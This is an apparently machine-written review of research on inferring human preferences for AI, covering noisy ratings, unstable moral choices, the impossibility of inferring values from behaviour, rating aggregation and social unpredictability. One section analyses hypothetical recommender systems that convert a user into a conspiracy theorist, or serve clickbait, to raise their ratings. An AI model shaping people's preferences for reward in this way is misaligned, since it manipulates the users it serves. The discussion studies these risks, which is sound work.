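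The Bradley–Terry formula shows how this can happen. Suppose 70 per cent of raters prefer one answer, which gives a gap of 0.85. If 30 per cent of the labels flip at random, the recorded share becomes

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58,

and the gap shrinks to ln(58/42), about 0.32. The preferred answer still scores higher, and accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher. With enough data, random flips don't change the order until they reach 50 per cent.

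Errors on close pairs do more damage than random errors. When Wu flipped the labels on the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest gaps, the small model ranked 40 per cent of test pairs differently from a model trained on clean labels. With the same number of random flips, it ranked about 20 per cent differently. This matters because people probably answer least reliably when two options seem almost equally good.

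### Whether people repeat their moral choices

Asking people the same question again is a more direct way to measure how reliable their answers are. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, did this with hypothetical decisions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the details in a different order. The larger of the two studies had 52 participants who answered enough questions to be included.

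In one difficult case, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependant and had waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years and could work longer hours afterwards, but had no dependants, was obese and had waited three years. Participants chose patient A 52.9 per cent of the time. On average, each person gave their own more common answer 86.4 per cent of the time. Across the controversial cases, 10 to 15 per cent of answers differed from the person's usual one, compared with 1 per cent or less in the easy cases. Only 5 of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time a pair was repeated.

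Boerstler and colleagues cite similar results from Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, who asked people whether someone should sacrifice a few lives to save others. Between 8 and 20 per cent of participants changed their answer.

In the case of patients A and B, people spent about 14 seconds on answers that went against their usual choice and 9 seconds on the rest, so haste doesn't explain the changes. The researchers also estimated each person's standards from all of their choices, and people changed their answers more often when the two patients were nearly equal by those standards.

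Fixed utilities with some random error would produce the same pattern. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone whose scores for two patients differ by 1.85 picks the higher-scoring one about 86 per cent of the time, rising to more than 99 per cent when the scores differ by 5. People could therefore have a ranking even though their answers to repeated pairs vary.

Boerstler and colleagues looked for a deeper change, in how people decided, by training a separate model on each session. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 79.6 per cent of all possible pairs. Each model learns from only 60 answers, so two models can disagree even when nothing has changed. To allow for this, the team ran the same test on simulated participants who always followed one fixed rule, and those models agreed 88.6 per cent of the time. The researchers take the difference as evidence of a deeper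 change. But the simulated participants never made a random error, so ordinary inconsistency could account for some or all of the difference.

### What unstable answers mean for a trained system

A system that asks each question once can't tell someone's usual answer from an exception. If a doctor gives her usual answer 86 per cent of the time, the system will record the opposite about one time in seven. Asking her three times and taking the majority would cut this to about one in twenty, provided her answers are independent. If someone chooses each of two patients equally often, asking more times won't produce a usual answer.

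Developers can't avoid the problem by asking only easy questions, because the hard cases reveal most about where someone draws the line between patients. Those are also the cases where her answers vary most. If she is indifferent between two patients, she can consistently choose one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. But a system that learned only from Monday's answer would treat it as a reason to favour one of them, when it matters to both patients who gets the kidney.

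*Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) proposes sampling people's views on kidney allocation repeatedly over time, so that the system is more likely to learn deeply held views than fleeting ones. This would filter out the effects of mood but not of habit, since someone can give the same unconsidered answer each time.

Boerstler and colleagues caution that their samples were small and mostly American, and that the participants had nothing at stake. Doctors or kidney patients might be either more or less consistent.

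### Context effects in people with stable preferences

Many psychologists explain context effects, such as the pull of a decoy, by saying that people construct their preferences as they choose. If so, the effects should fade once people know what they like. Liu and Trueblood tested this by paying people to count shapes on a screen. Participants chose between jobs such as counting among 16 objects three times or among 12 objects four times, with or without a decoy job. In some parts of the experiment they had to do the job they chose, so they could learn whether they preferred fewer screens or less crowded ones.

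Context effects still appeared after people had this experience. Liu and Trueblood suggest that participants had learned how much each feature of a job mattered to them but kept comparing the jobs with one another. A context effect therefore does not prove that someone's preferences are unstable, which weakens one argument for the view that people form preferences when asked about them.

The result doesn't fit neatly with the opposing view either. In Howes and colleagues' model, which derives context effects from fixed utilities, the effects should shrink as people's estimates improve, and experience should improve those estimates. The usual effects were also reversed, so adding a decoy made people less likely to choose the job it was meant to help. Liu and Trueblood ran another experiment, with consumer goods and gambles, and concluded that this reversal was robust.

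A preference can also be repeatable without being a stored ranking. *Learning What to Want* describes a chooser who stores no utilities. She remembers which options were acceptable in past situations and gives more weight to situations with similar menus. If she meets the same menu with the same memories, she will tend to choose the same way, but a different menu will lead her to draw on different memories. The reversals between choosing and pricing are also regular, which makes them strong evidence that preferences depend on the question. Answers that merely vary from day to day could be noise around a fixed ranking.

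### Systems that change the preferences they learn

Asking can also affect what people want later. Wu cites experiments in which people went on to favour faces they wrongly believed they had chosen. In others, secretly reversing people's answers about politics shifted how they intended to vote. A system that deals with someone every day has many more chances to change what they want, and it may gain by doing so.

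Carroll and colleagues study this with a model in which a person's reward function depends on their state of mind, which the system's actions can alter. In one example, a recommender system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100 before his conversion and +100 afterwards. Suppose he rates everything else at 0 and the system tries to maximise the total of his ratings, each taken at the time of the recommendation. Over ten recommendations, it gets −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 by converting him and 0 by leaving him alone. The system can reach this result without misjudging Bob's preferences at any point.

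Using Bob's initial preferences throughout would protect him if he started out as a sceptic. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would try to keep him one. Similarly, if Derek dreams of being a poet but would hate the life, a system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even after he came to regret it. Judging by a person's final preferences is no safer, because the system can then gain by shaping them.

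Making the system look only one step ahead doesn't solve the problem either. Such a system would not convert Bob, since it would lose 100 on the first step, but it would show people clickbait, which gets clicks at first but loses their trust over time. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either risks unwanted influence or can make the system too cautious. One of the most cautious allows the system to act only if every version of the person would like the result at least as much as if the system did nothing. In Bob's case, the system would therefore do nothing.

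These cases are invented, and the numbers don't show which influence is bad. The figures would be the same if a good teacher had replaced the recommendations with music lessons that a reluctant pupil grew to love.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites some evidence from real platforms. In a Facebook experiment on 689,003 people, changing what users saw altered the emotions they expressed. In another study, people who lost access to Facebook before the 2018 American election became less politically polarised. Neither result shows a platform changing someone's values as thoroughly as the recommender changes Bob's.

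Kanwal and Tran think that AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, and propose limits on how they do so. A system should not set people's immediate wants against their deeper commitments, or make factual errors behind their preferences worse. People should be able to endorse the outcome in hindsight, and when the system is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open. It should also not shift their preferences too far or too fast. To measure the shift, Kanwal and Tran compare a person's expected preferences under the system with those under some baseline, and add up the differences over time:

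total influence = the sum over all steps of the distance between the two sets of preferences.

Both the total and the change at each step must stay below set limits. Kanwal and Tran have not tested the proposal in experiments, and they leave open how to measure the distance and where to set the limits.

Bob approves of his conversion once it has happened, so endorsement in hindsight would not protect him. He would have to rely largely on the limit on influence, which depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that an educational system might be best compared with a human tutor, since a pupil who learned nothing would be a poor standard. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination, because a system that stayed close to that baseline would leave the harm in place.

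## The case that behaviour alone cannot reveal values

Suppose everyone has settled preferences after all, and a machine has watched one woman for so long that it can predict what she will do in any situation. The machine still could not work out what she wants, because her behaviour would fit every possible set of aims, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

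The argument models a person as two parts, a reward function and a planner. Her reward function gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. Her planner is the process that turns those numbers into behaviour, including all her skill, laziness and bias. Together they produce her policy, a complete list of what she does in every situation. The machine observes only the policy and has to infer both parts from it.

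### Three explanations of one choice

Suppose the woman always chooses cake over salad. At least three explanations predict this perfectly:

- She likes cake better (cake 1, salad 0), and her planner picks whatever she likes more.
- She likes salad better (cake −1, salad 0), and her planner picks whatever she likes less.
- She doesn't care (0 for both), and her planner picks cake out of habit.

The third explanation leads to the general result. A planner that ignores the reward function and outputs her policy will produce the same behaviour from any reward function. So for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial.

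Watching her in more situations would settle some other doubts. If she has only ever chosen between cake and salad, for example, offering her soup would help show whether she likes it. But more observation can't resolve the ambiguity about her planner, because her policy already covers every situation. If she is a salad-lover who perversely chooses whatever she likes less, she will do the same when offered soup, and the machine still won't be able to distinguish her from someone with the opposite tastes who chooses what she likes more.

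### The cost of a wrong guess

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the possible damage as regret, the difference between the reward the machine could have earned for the woman and the reward it does earn. They use a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues, who showed that whatever the machine does, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest possible regret.

Suppose the machine has to serve her either cake or salad. Its largest possible regret is 2, from serving the dish worth −1 when the other was worth 1. If it always serves cake, its regret could be 2, because she might be a perverse salad-lover. If it tosses a coin, its average reward is 0 whichever dish she prefers, so its regret is 1, half the maximum. No other probability of serving cake gives a lower worst case. But a machine that had never seen her eat could toss the same coin, so the perfect record of her behaviour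 does not improve the worst case.

This only bounds the worst case and gives no reason to think real people are perverse salad-lovers. Almost anyone would dismiss that explanation as absurd, but it is harder to say what would justify a machine in dismissing it too.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often choose the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward function. Their argument has four steps.

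1. Any explanation that fits the woman's behaviour can be used to generate her policy, by running the planner on the reward function. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself.
2. Some useless explanations are hardly longer than that. One consists of her policy, an instruction to ignore rewards, and a reward of 0 for everything. Another gives a reward of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and adds an instruction to pick the highest number. If she misses a train, this explanation implies that she wanted to miss it.
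3. A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to describe her biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible explanation would have to specify how strong this effect is for each person, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.
4. Even if the razor did favour the sensible explanation, it would not rule out its mirror image. Put a minus sign in front of every reward, and have the planner reverse the signs again before it starts. The behaviour is the same and the program is barely longer, but a machine that accepted this explanation would try to give the woman the opposite of what she wants.

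The third step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with evidence that people's judgements of rationality vary. Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People also disagree about which choices are rational in the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds when they heard an argument for the other side. Finding a sensible explanation would therefore require knowing whose judgement to follow, and the woman's policy doesn't contain that information. The fourth step doesn't depend on the conjecture.

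### Other ways to measure simplicity

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the single character 0 and all the others are enormously long. Their theorem would be false in that language. They therefore limit it to "reasonable" languages, in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign or finding the largest number in a list, take only short programs. This leaves a gap in the proof, because there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

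However, the gap is of little use to someone building a machine, because she would have to know which explanation was sensible before she could invent a language that favoured it.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much either. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves the habit explanation among the simplest, since it runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three explanations of the cake, but it would still allow an explanation that uses habit in some situations and reward-for-everything in the rest, with the division adjusted until the planner and the reward function were equally complex.

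### What the machine has to assume

Armstrong and Mindermann see their result as an instance of a problem David Hume raised in the eighteenth century. Hume argued that no one can conclude what ought to be from what is without a further premise. Inferring the woman's reward function (what ought to be) from her behaviour (what is) likewise requires a normative assumption about what counts as a person's real aim or as a mistake, and observation alone cannot supply it.

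Researchers who use the Bradley–Terry model to infer preferences from choices assume that people usually pick what they prefer. Suppose 70 per cent of people choose Paris over London. If the model's reliability factor β is 1, the utility of Paris is 0.85 higher than that of London. If β is −1, meaning that people tend to pick the worse option, the utility of London is 0.85 higher. Both versions predict the same 70 to 30 split, so the choices alone cannot show which is right.

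The comparison with Hume has a weakness. Hume was writing about what people ought to do, whereas what a woman wants for supper may be a fact about her mind. If it is, evidence from inside her head could help show what she wants, even though her behaviour doesn't settle it.

Armstrong and Mindermann explore this possibility with a game of poker. Alice has a very strong hand, and only one unlikely pair of cards would give Bob a better one. Bob bets confidently, and Alice stays in. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he will. She makes the same choice in both cases but reaches it by a different calculation. If Alice were a computer program, someone could read her code and see which calculation she made.

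Even then, the reader would have to assume that a variable labelled "probability of winning" really represents that probability. A human brain has no labels. Observers could watch how a human Alice plays when she knows Bob's cards, but they would interpret those games using their existing assumptions about people.

### Giving machines the assumptions people share

People judge one another's aims and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Since the proof applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. A developer could try to build the same assumptions into a machine. The proof shows that the assumptions are necessary, but it doesn't show that they must be elaborate. Assuming that people usually choose the food they like is enough to deal with the perverse salad-lover.

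A model of a particular bias makes an assumption of this kind, because it classes some behaviour as error. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes supplying this information through examples instead. Researchers record how people behave on tasks where their aims are known, and the machine learns to infer aims from behaviour. Mezzadri and Woodford's number task, in which people earned money for picking the higher average, would be a suitable example. The method relies on people making similar mistakes when their aims are unknown, and the known tasks cannot confirm that they do.

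Shared assumptions are least helpful where people disagree. Almost everyone would agree that Lichtenstein and Slovic's students preferred more money to less, but that doesn't determine whether their choices or their prices were mistaken.

Machines also need these assumptions to recognise manipulation. Suppose a man buys a watch after an AI system shows him a manipulative advertisement. He may now want the watch, or the advertisement may have overridden his judgement, and his purchase fits both explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann propose to count an action as overriding someone's reward function if it leads them to act in ways that cause high regret by their own standards. Applying that definition requires already knowing the person's standards.

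Under Armstrong and Mindermann's definition, leaving someone alone also causes regret if he plans badly, so a machine that maximised his reward would have a reason to take over his decisions. They note that their framework has no concept of self-determination that would count against this.

### When the assumptions are slightly wrong

In practice, researchers have to assume something about the planner and will get it partly wrong. The formal work on this concerns inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from a series of actions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) separates two kinds of error. In statistical misspecification, the machine's formulas are too limited to represent the person's behaviour. In behavioural misspecification, the person doesn't make decisions in the way the method assumes. The method then still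 produces a well-defined reward function, but it need not be the person's own. The machine may predict the person's actions accurately and show no sign of a problem.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows when a wrong assumption about how someone plans does limited harm. Suppose a woman's behaviour is exactly what the assumed planner would produce from a reward function close to her own. If the machine then applies what it has learned in a new environment, it will do about as well by her standards as she would herself, apart from the usual error from limited data. Misjudging how reliably she chooses is one such error, since it only rescales her rewards. The resulting loss grows with the square of the error.

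The guarantee depends on that nearby reward function, and the perverse salad-lover doesn't have one, because a normal planner would need the reverse of her reward function to behave as she does. The theory also excludes people who never vary their choices. An occasional salad helps show how much someone prefers cake, but a person who eats cake every time might prefer it slightly or enormously. *Supervised Reward Inference* cites other work in which inference was highly sensitive to errors in the model of behaviour.

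### The guest and the last apple

The economist Amartya Sen had earlier argued, in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

*External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) quotes Amartya Sen's example of a dinner guest who can take the last apple in a basket or have nothing, and politely takes nothing. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one. Under strict revealed preference, these choices contradict each other, because she prefers nothing to an apple in the first case and an apple to nothing in the second. But both choices follow from her liking apples and having good manners. A machine that treated the difference as a bias might try to correct it by handing her the last apple.

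Sen's second example resembles the stereo buyer who learns about the market from the models on display. Someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays at home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, because the extra option reveals something about the host. The second apple, by contrast, gives no information about the first and only changes whether taking it would be rude.

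Bossert and Suzumura reply that economists can keep the usual theory if they write the norm into it. They list the options that a norm forbids on each menu, then require that the person's choice be the best of what remains. If the norm forbids taking the last apple, the guest's choices are consistent with preferring an apple to nothing. The list can include any prohibitions, as long as at least one option remains on every menu.

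This freedom supports Sen's argument. If economists could choose the list to fit the behaviour, they could forbid everything a person didn't choose, and any choices would count as rational. The list plays much the same role as the planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof. The theory is informative only if someone knows which norms the guest accepts, and her two choices don't reveal them. A guest with no manners who only enjoys having a choice of apples would make the same choices.

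### Raters whose differences are hidden

Chatbot developers usually learn from many people at once. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what happens when people's answers depend on hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rating but that the reward model doesn't receive as input, such as the rater's identity, mood or instructions.

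If developers compare every pair of answers equally often, a Bradley–Terry reward model provably ranks the answers by their average win rate, which is how often an answer beats each of the others, averaged over all of them. Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count, and it can produce a different winner from majority voting.

Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each answer in the left-hand column wins.

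| | against A | against B | against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most raters prefer A to B, and most prefer A to C, but B has the highest average win rate because everyone prefers it to C. If C's score is fixed at 0, the fitted scores are about 1.55 for B and 1.24 for A, so the model predicts that 42 per cent of raters would choose A over B. In fact 60 per cent do, and more ratings would not correct the error.

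The result also depends on C, which nobody ranks first. Without C, A would beat B by 60 to 40. So adding a poor option can change the winner even when every rater has a fixed ranking and answers honestly. In the Paris and London example, the decoy changed people's choices, but here the change comes entirely from combining the rankings of people who disagree.

B may still be the better answer. Suppose the larger group values A at 10, B at 9 and C at 0, and the smaller group values B at 10, C at 5 and A at 0. B then averages 9.4 and A averages 6. If the larger group instead values B at 1, and the smaller group values B at 2 and C at 1, A's average is still 6 but B's falls to 1.4. The comparisons are identical in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. *Direct Alignment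 with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) extends the analysis to direct preference optimisation, which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model, and finds that this method also follows the Borda count.

### When pooling does harm

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help poorer students pay for college. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the wealthy make up 80 per cent of users and each loses 1 unit of utility from seeing this information, while each of the other 20 per cent gains 50. Including it raises average utility by 9.2 units, but 80 per cent of the ratings go against it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

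Pooling is harmless in some cases. If raters' opinions vary around the average in the same way for every answer, and independently from one answer to the next, the model's ranking will normally match the ranking by average utility. The grants don't meet this condition because opinions about them differ far more than opinions about, say, essay deadlines. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that averaging utilities is also risky, since it can give the most influence to the people with the most extreme preferences.

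Raters may also gain by lying. If the 60 per cent who favour A falsely ranked C second and B last, B's average win rate would fall to 40 per cent and A would come top with 60. A machine that took this ranking at face value would misjudge what these raters think of C.

As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained the reward model to give each answer a range of possible scores. They tested this on a public dataset in which raters had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, and they did not tell the model which criterion applied to each comparison. The mean scores accounted for 53 per cent of the variation in the combined data, compared with 89 per cent for helpfulness alone and 77 per cent for harmlessness alone, so the method had detected that the combined data lacked some information.

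They also used prompts written to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1 per cent of these prompts. The best new version, which scored each answer by the low end of its range of possible scores, did so for 13.4 per cent. On harmless prompts, it picked the more helpful answer 66.2 per cent of the time, compared with 68.2 per cent for the ordinary model. Using the low end of the range makes sense when the disagreement is about harm, but for the college chatbot it could lower the score of the grant information because users disagree about it.

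### What comparisons can identify

Raters can split evenly between two answers for different reasons. Half may firmly prefer each answer, all may be choosing at random, or none may have a preference but all have to pick one. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous choices between two answers cannot distinguish these cases, however many choices there are. Developers should personalise the chatbot in the first case, average out the noise in the second, and ask a better question in the third.

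Two changes to the questions would provide the missing information. One is to let raters say that they have no preference. The other is to ask some raters the same question twice, and compare how often two different people disagree with how often one person disagrees with herself. The gap between these rates measures lasting disagreement between people:

lasting disagreement = 2 × (rate between different people − rate within one person).

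The result is 1 if raters split into two equal camps that always give the same answers, because two different raters then disagree half the time on average and no rater disagrees with herself. The result is 0 if everyone chooses at random, because raters then disagree with themselves as often as they disagree with each other, which is half the time.

Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on simulated data, with 512 anonymous answers per question and up to 64 repeated pairs. They also assume that a person's two answers are independent once you account for her stable opinion, so someone who remembered her first answer and repeated it would look more committed than she is. They don't claim that every lasting disagreement reflects different values, since a lasting bias would produce the same figures.

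Other researchers recommend asking raters for more than a choice between two answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes work on hidden groups of raters that calls for a third response or other richer feedback. Raheja and Pochhi report a proof that developers need rankings of at least three answers to identify the different types of rater.

When the Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit the data, developers still get scores from it. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that training finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the data, giving more weight to the pairs that raters compare more often. In the example of the three answers, A and B would tie if developers compared A with B twice as often as each of the other pairs. If they compared A with B more often than that, A would come top. The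 winner would therefore depend on how often developers compared each pair, even if the raters' preferences stayed the same.

A perfect fit doesn't show that the scores measure what people value either. According to Pukdee and colleagues, the model fits exactly if developers draw every winning answer from one source and every losing answer, independently, from another. An answer's score is then the logarithm of how much more likely the first source is to produce it than the second. If the sources were a strong chatbot and a weak one, the scores would measure how the two differ, and developers could have produced them without asking anyone to judge an answer.

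A third option can also help a machine understand a single person. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) models someone whose choices combine a deliberate ranking with the influence of a second mental system. Her choices between two options cannot separate the ranking from that influence. But adding a third option changes her relative chances of choosing the first two, which breaks Luce's axiom, and the directions of these changes across all three pairs reveal her deliberate ranking. This works only if people choose as the model describes. A machine that then served her deliberate ranking would also be assuming that her considered judgements, not her impulses, are what she really wants.

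## The case that people and societies resist forecasting

A machine judges what a person will want next from what she has already done, so its judgement is partly a forecast. A delivery app that lists burgers first because she ordered one last week is predicting that she will want one again tonight. A doctor who tells a woman with coeliac disease that she needs to avoid gluten is predicting that eating it will damage her gut. Even a judgement about a person's values is partly a forecast, because her values depend on reflection she may not have done yet.

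Armstrong and Mindermann's proof assumed a machine that could already predict what a person would do in every situation. Several philosophers doubt that any machine could do this, and argue that more data would not make people's actions predictable. If they are right, a machine's errors should grow the further ahead it predicts, however well it models people's choices.

### MacIntyre's four sources of unpredictability

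The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre makes a well-known version of the argument in *After Virtue* (1981). He criticizes managers and civil servants who claim authority because social science supposedly lets them predict the results of their policies. MacIntyre thinks social science has a poor record of prediction. He writes that no economist foresaw stagflation, the combination of high inflation and a stagnant economy. He also cites a 1975 study in which sophisticated economic forecasts did worse than simple rules, such as assuming that inflation over the next six months would match the last six. He traces such failures to new concepts, decisions that people have not yet made, people's attempts to anticipate one another, and chance.

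MacIntyre borrows an example from Karl Popper to show why nobody can predict a new concept. Someone in the Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. Asked what a wheel is, the forecaster describes the rim, the spokes and the axle. That description is itself the invention of the wheel, so nobody can invent it later. People could predict a flying machine before one was invented, since anyone who knows about birds and machines can combine the two ideas. But nobody who studied Athenian tastes before the late sixth century BC could have predicted that Athenians would come to love tragedy.

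This comes close to showing that one narrow kind of prediction is impossible. Nobody can describe a radically new idea in advance, but someone might still predict that one will appear, or how fast an existing idea will spread. MacIntyre adds an argument from mathematics, which proves less than he claims. The logician Alonzo Church showed that no procedure can sort every formula of arithmetic into the provable and the unprovable. MacIntyre concludes that no program could predict which open problems mathematicians will solve in the next ten years. But a program could get some of them right without sorting every formula, for example by finding the proofs itself.

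Decisions are also hard to forecast because people can't know what they will choose while they are still deciding, as when a chess player is choosing between moving his knight and his bishop. Someone watching him might know which he will move, but she can't predict her own undecided actions, and those may affect his. MacIntyre considers a player whose identical twin always makes the same moves. If the player learns that his twin faced this position yesterday, but not what the twin did, he can predict that he will make the same move but not which move that is.

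This limit matters only to the extent that the forecaster affects the person. It doesn't apply to a researcher who studies old chess records and never meets the players. But what a recommender system shows people tonight affects what they choose tonight, so the limit applies there. The developers could run a copy of the system to see what it would recommend, but they would still have to predict how people would respond.

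People also try to predict one another. To guess a rival's next move, a person has to guess what the rival expects her to do, what the rival thinks she expects, and so on, while both try to be hard to predict. Their deceptions can also fool outsiders. In 1968 two researchers published a simulation of the Vietnam War that relied on official American figures, which the military had systematically falsified. The Tet offensive then contradicted the simulation's predictions.

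Several contests can also go on at once. A union leader bargaining over wages may be hoping for a job with the employer when he retires. A machine that took his concessions as evidence of what his members wanted would misjudge the members. Real conflicts also have no fixed list of players. MacIntyre describes a board game of the battle of Gettysburg in which a fairly good player can win as the Confederates, although their general, Robert E. Lee, lost. The player knows from the start which units will fight and where, but Lee didn't know he was about to fight the battle of Gettysburg.

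Game theorists study this kind of mutual adjustment. In Cato Unbound's *Fox-Hedging or Knowing* (2011), the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita claims that they can allow for it "with some success", and gives bandwidth auctions as an example. In one simple game, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they don't. If either player showed heads more often than tails, the other could exploit it, so game theorists predict that each will show heads half the time, but not which side either will show next.

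MacIntyre's remaining source of unpredictability is chance. King William III died after his horse stumbled on a molehill. Napoleon had a cold at Waterloo and left command to Marshal Ney, who sent in the Imperial Guard two hours too late. Accidents also affect what people want, as when someone takes up the cello because a neighbour was throwing one out. Such events may have ordinary causes, but no forecaster can track them all.

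### What MacIntyre thinks people can predict

MacIntyre thinks social life is partly predictable. People keep schedules, so a cook can expect the diners at eight. They also share expectations they have never discussed. When the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York without agreeing on a place, most chose Grand Central Station at noon. People can rely on statistical patterns, such as colds in winter, without knowing what causes them. Snowstorms, malnutrition and other natural causes limit what people can do. Some social causes also have reliable effects. In nineteenth- and twentieth-century Britain and Germany, a child's class largely determined her chances of an education.

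Some of these regularities concern needs. Malnutrition harms a child whatever new ideas people come up with, so it is much safer to predict that she will need food at thirty than to predict which music she will love.

The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3*, a summary of the book, points out that these concessions do little to weaken MacIntyre's argument, because the officials he criticises base their authority on much grander claims than rough forecasts.

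MacIntyre also thinks people have good reason to remain somewhat unpredictable. They depend on other people's regular habits to make long-term plans, but try to stay partly opaque themselves, especially to anyone who might use predictions to control them. A woman who notices that an app always guesses her order may choose something else for that reason alone. If the app then inferred that her tastes had changed, it would be wrong.

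He admits he has no proof that human life will always be unpredictable, and he doesn't deny that actions have causes. He writes that a computer with its own goals and rivals would be just as unable to foresee new ideas or accidents, even though engineers could explain everything it did in electrical terms.

In an earlier paper, *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972), MacIntyre made the stronger claim that attempts at scientific explanation in those fields were bound to fail. Morrison (1972), in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, rejected this position, replying that it would leave no social science at all. Taylor (1972), in *A Response to MacIntyre*, agreed with much of the paper but traced the unpredictability instead to the way people interpret themselves, which helps to make many events what they are. For example, a man who has always called his long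 hours loyalty may come to call them exploitation. His new view of himself is part of the change in what he wants from his employer, so a forecaster would have to predict both.

### Popper on future knowledge

Popper was arguing against historicism, his name for theories, including Marxism, that claim to foretell the course of history. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his claim of 1957 that such prediction is impossible "for strictly logical reasons". His argument begins with these steps:

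1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

The second step, that no one can predict future discoveries, is the least obvious. If someone could work out today what scientists will discover in 2050, they would already know it today. Popper argued that no predictor, human or machine, can use scientific methods to predict its own future results.

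One person can still predict what another will learn. A teacher has a good idea of what her pupils will know by June, and a doctor who has seen a patient's blood test can predict that the patient will stop eating burgers after seeing the results. Popper therefore applied the argument to whole societies, because no one already knows what a society will later learn.

Popper's conclusion goes further than his premises. If new knowledge influences history without fully determining it, people might still be able to predict whatever it doesn't affect. Popper accepted this. He thought economists could test their theories by predicting what would happen under stated conditions, and he denied only that anyone could predict events to the extent that they depend on new knowledge. Mises Wire mentions a similar defence of Marx, that he described tendencies rather than inevitable events.

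Understood this way, the argument poses a serious problem for a system that has to act on what people will value in thirty years, but not for one that predicts what someone will eat tonight.

### Whether complexity makes prediction impossible

Other arguments for impossibility start from the complexity of societies. Lohse (2024), in *Social Emergence and Unpredictability*, examines several and finds that none succeeds.

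In November 1989, a spokesman for East Germany's ruling party improvised an answer at a press conference, which led to the sudden opening of the Berlin Wall. Nobody could have forecast this a month earlier. Some philosophers see it as an example of chaos in the mathematical sense, in which tiny initial differences grow until two nearly identical systems behave quite differently. Because nobody can measure a society perfectly, nobody could predict a chaotic one for long.

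Lohse accepts that chaos would be a barrier for human forecasters, but argues that researchers have no uncontroversial example of it in a society. To demonstrate it, they would need a mathematical model and long, accurate records. They would also have to decide whether the system they were modelling was East Germany, both Germanys or something larger. Researchers dispute even the evidence for chaos in stock markets. The press conference story could equally be a case of ordinary ignorance.

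The sociologist Niklas Luhmann argued that organisations are unpredictable because each reacts through structures that have built up over its own history, and outsiders can't know those structures in enough detail. Lohse replies that researchers can interview staff and read internal documents. They can't observe people's thoughts, but they can find stable patterns of behaviour and use them to judge which outcomes are likely.

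Lohse defends rough forecasts, however, and says nobody expects to predict exactly what an organisation will do on a given day. A machine that chooses one woman's supper has to predict something almost as specific. It can fail even if social scientists are good at forecasting how whole organisations or populations will behave.

McIntyre (2010), in *McIntyre on MacIntyre*, argues that social science is messy because people don't yet understand or describe its subject well enough, and that they can get better at both. His example is an experiment by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper, who offered jam to supermarket shoppers. Of those who visited a stall with 24 jams, 3 per cent used a coupon to buy jam, compared with 30 per cent of those who visited a stall with six. McIntyre concludes that people want fewer choices, whether they know it or not.

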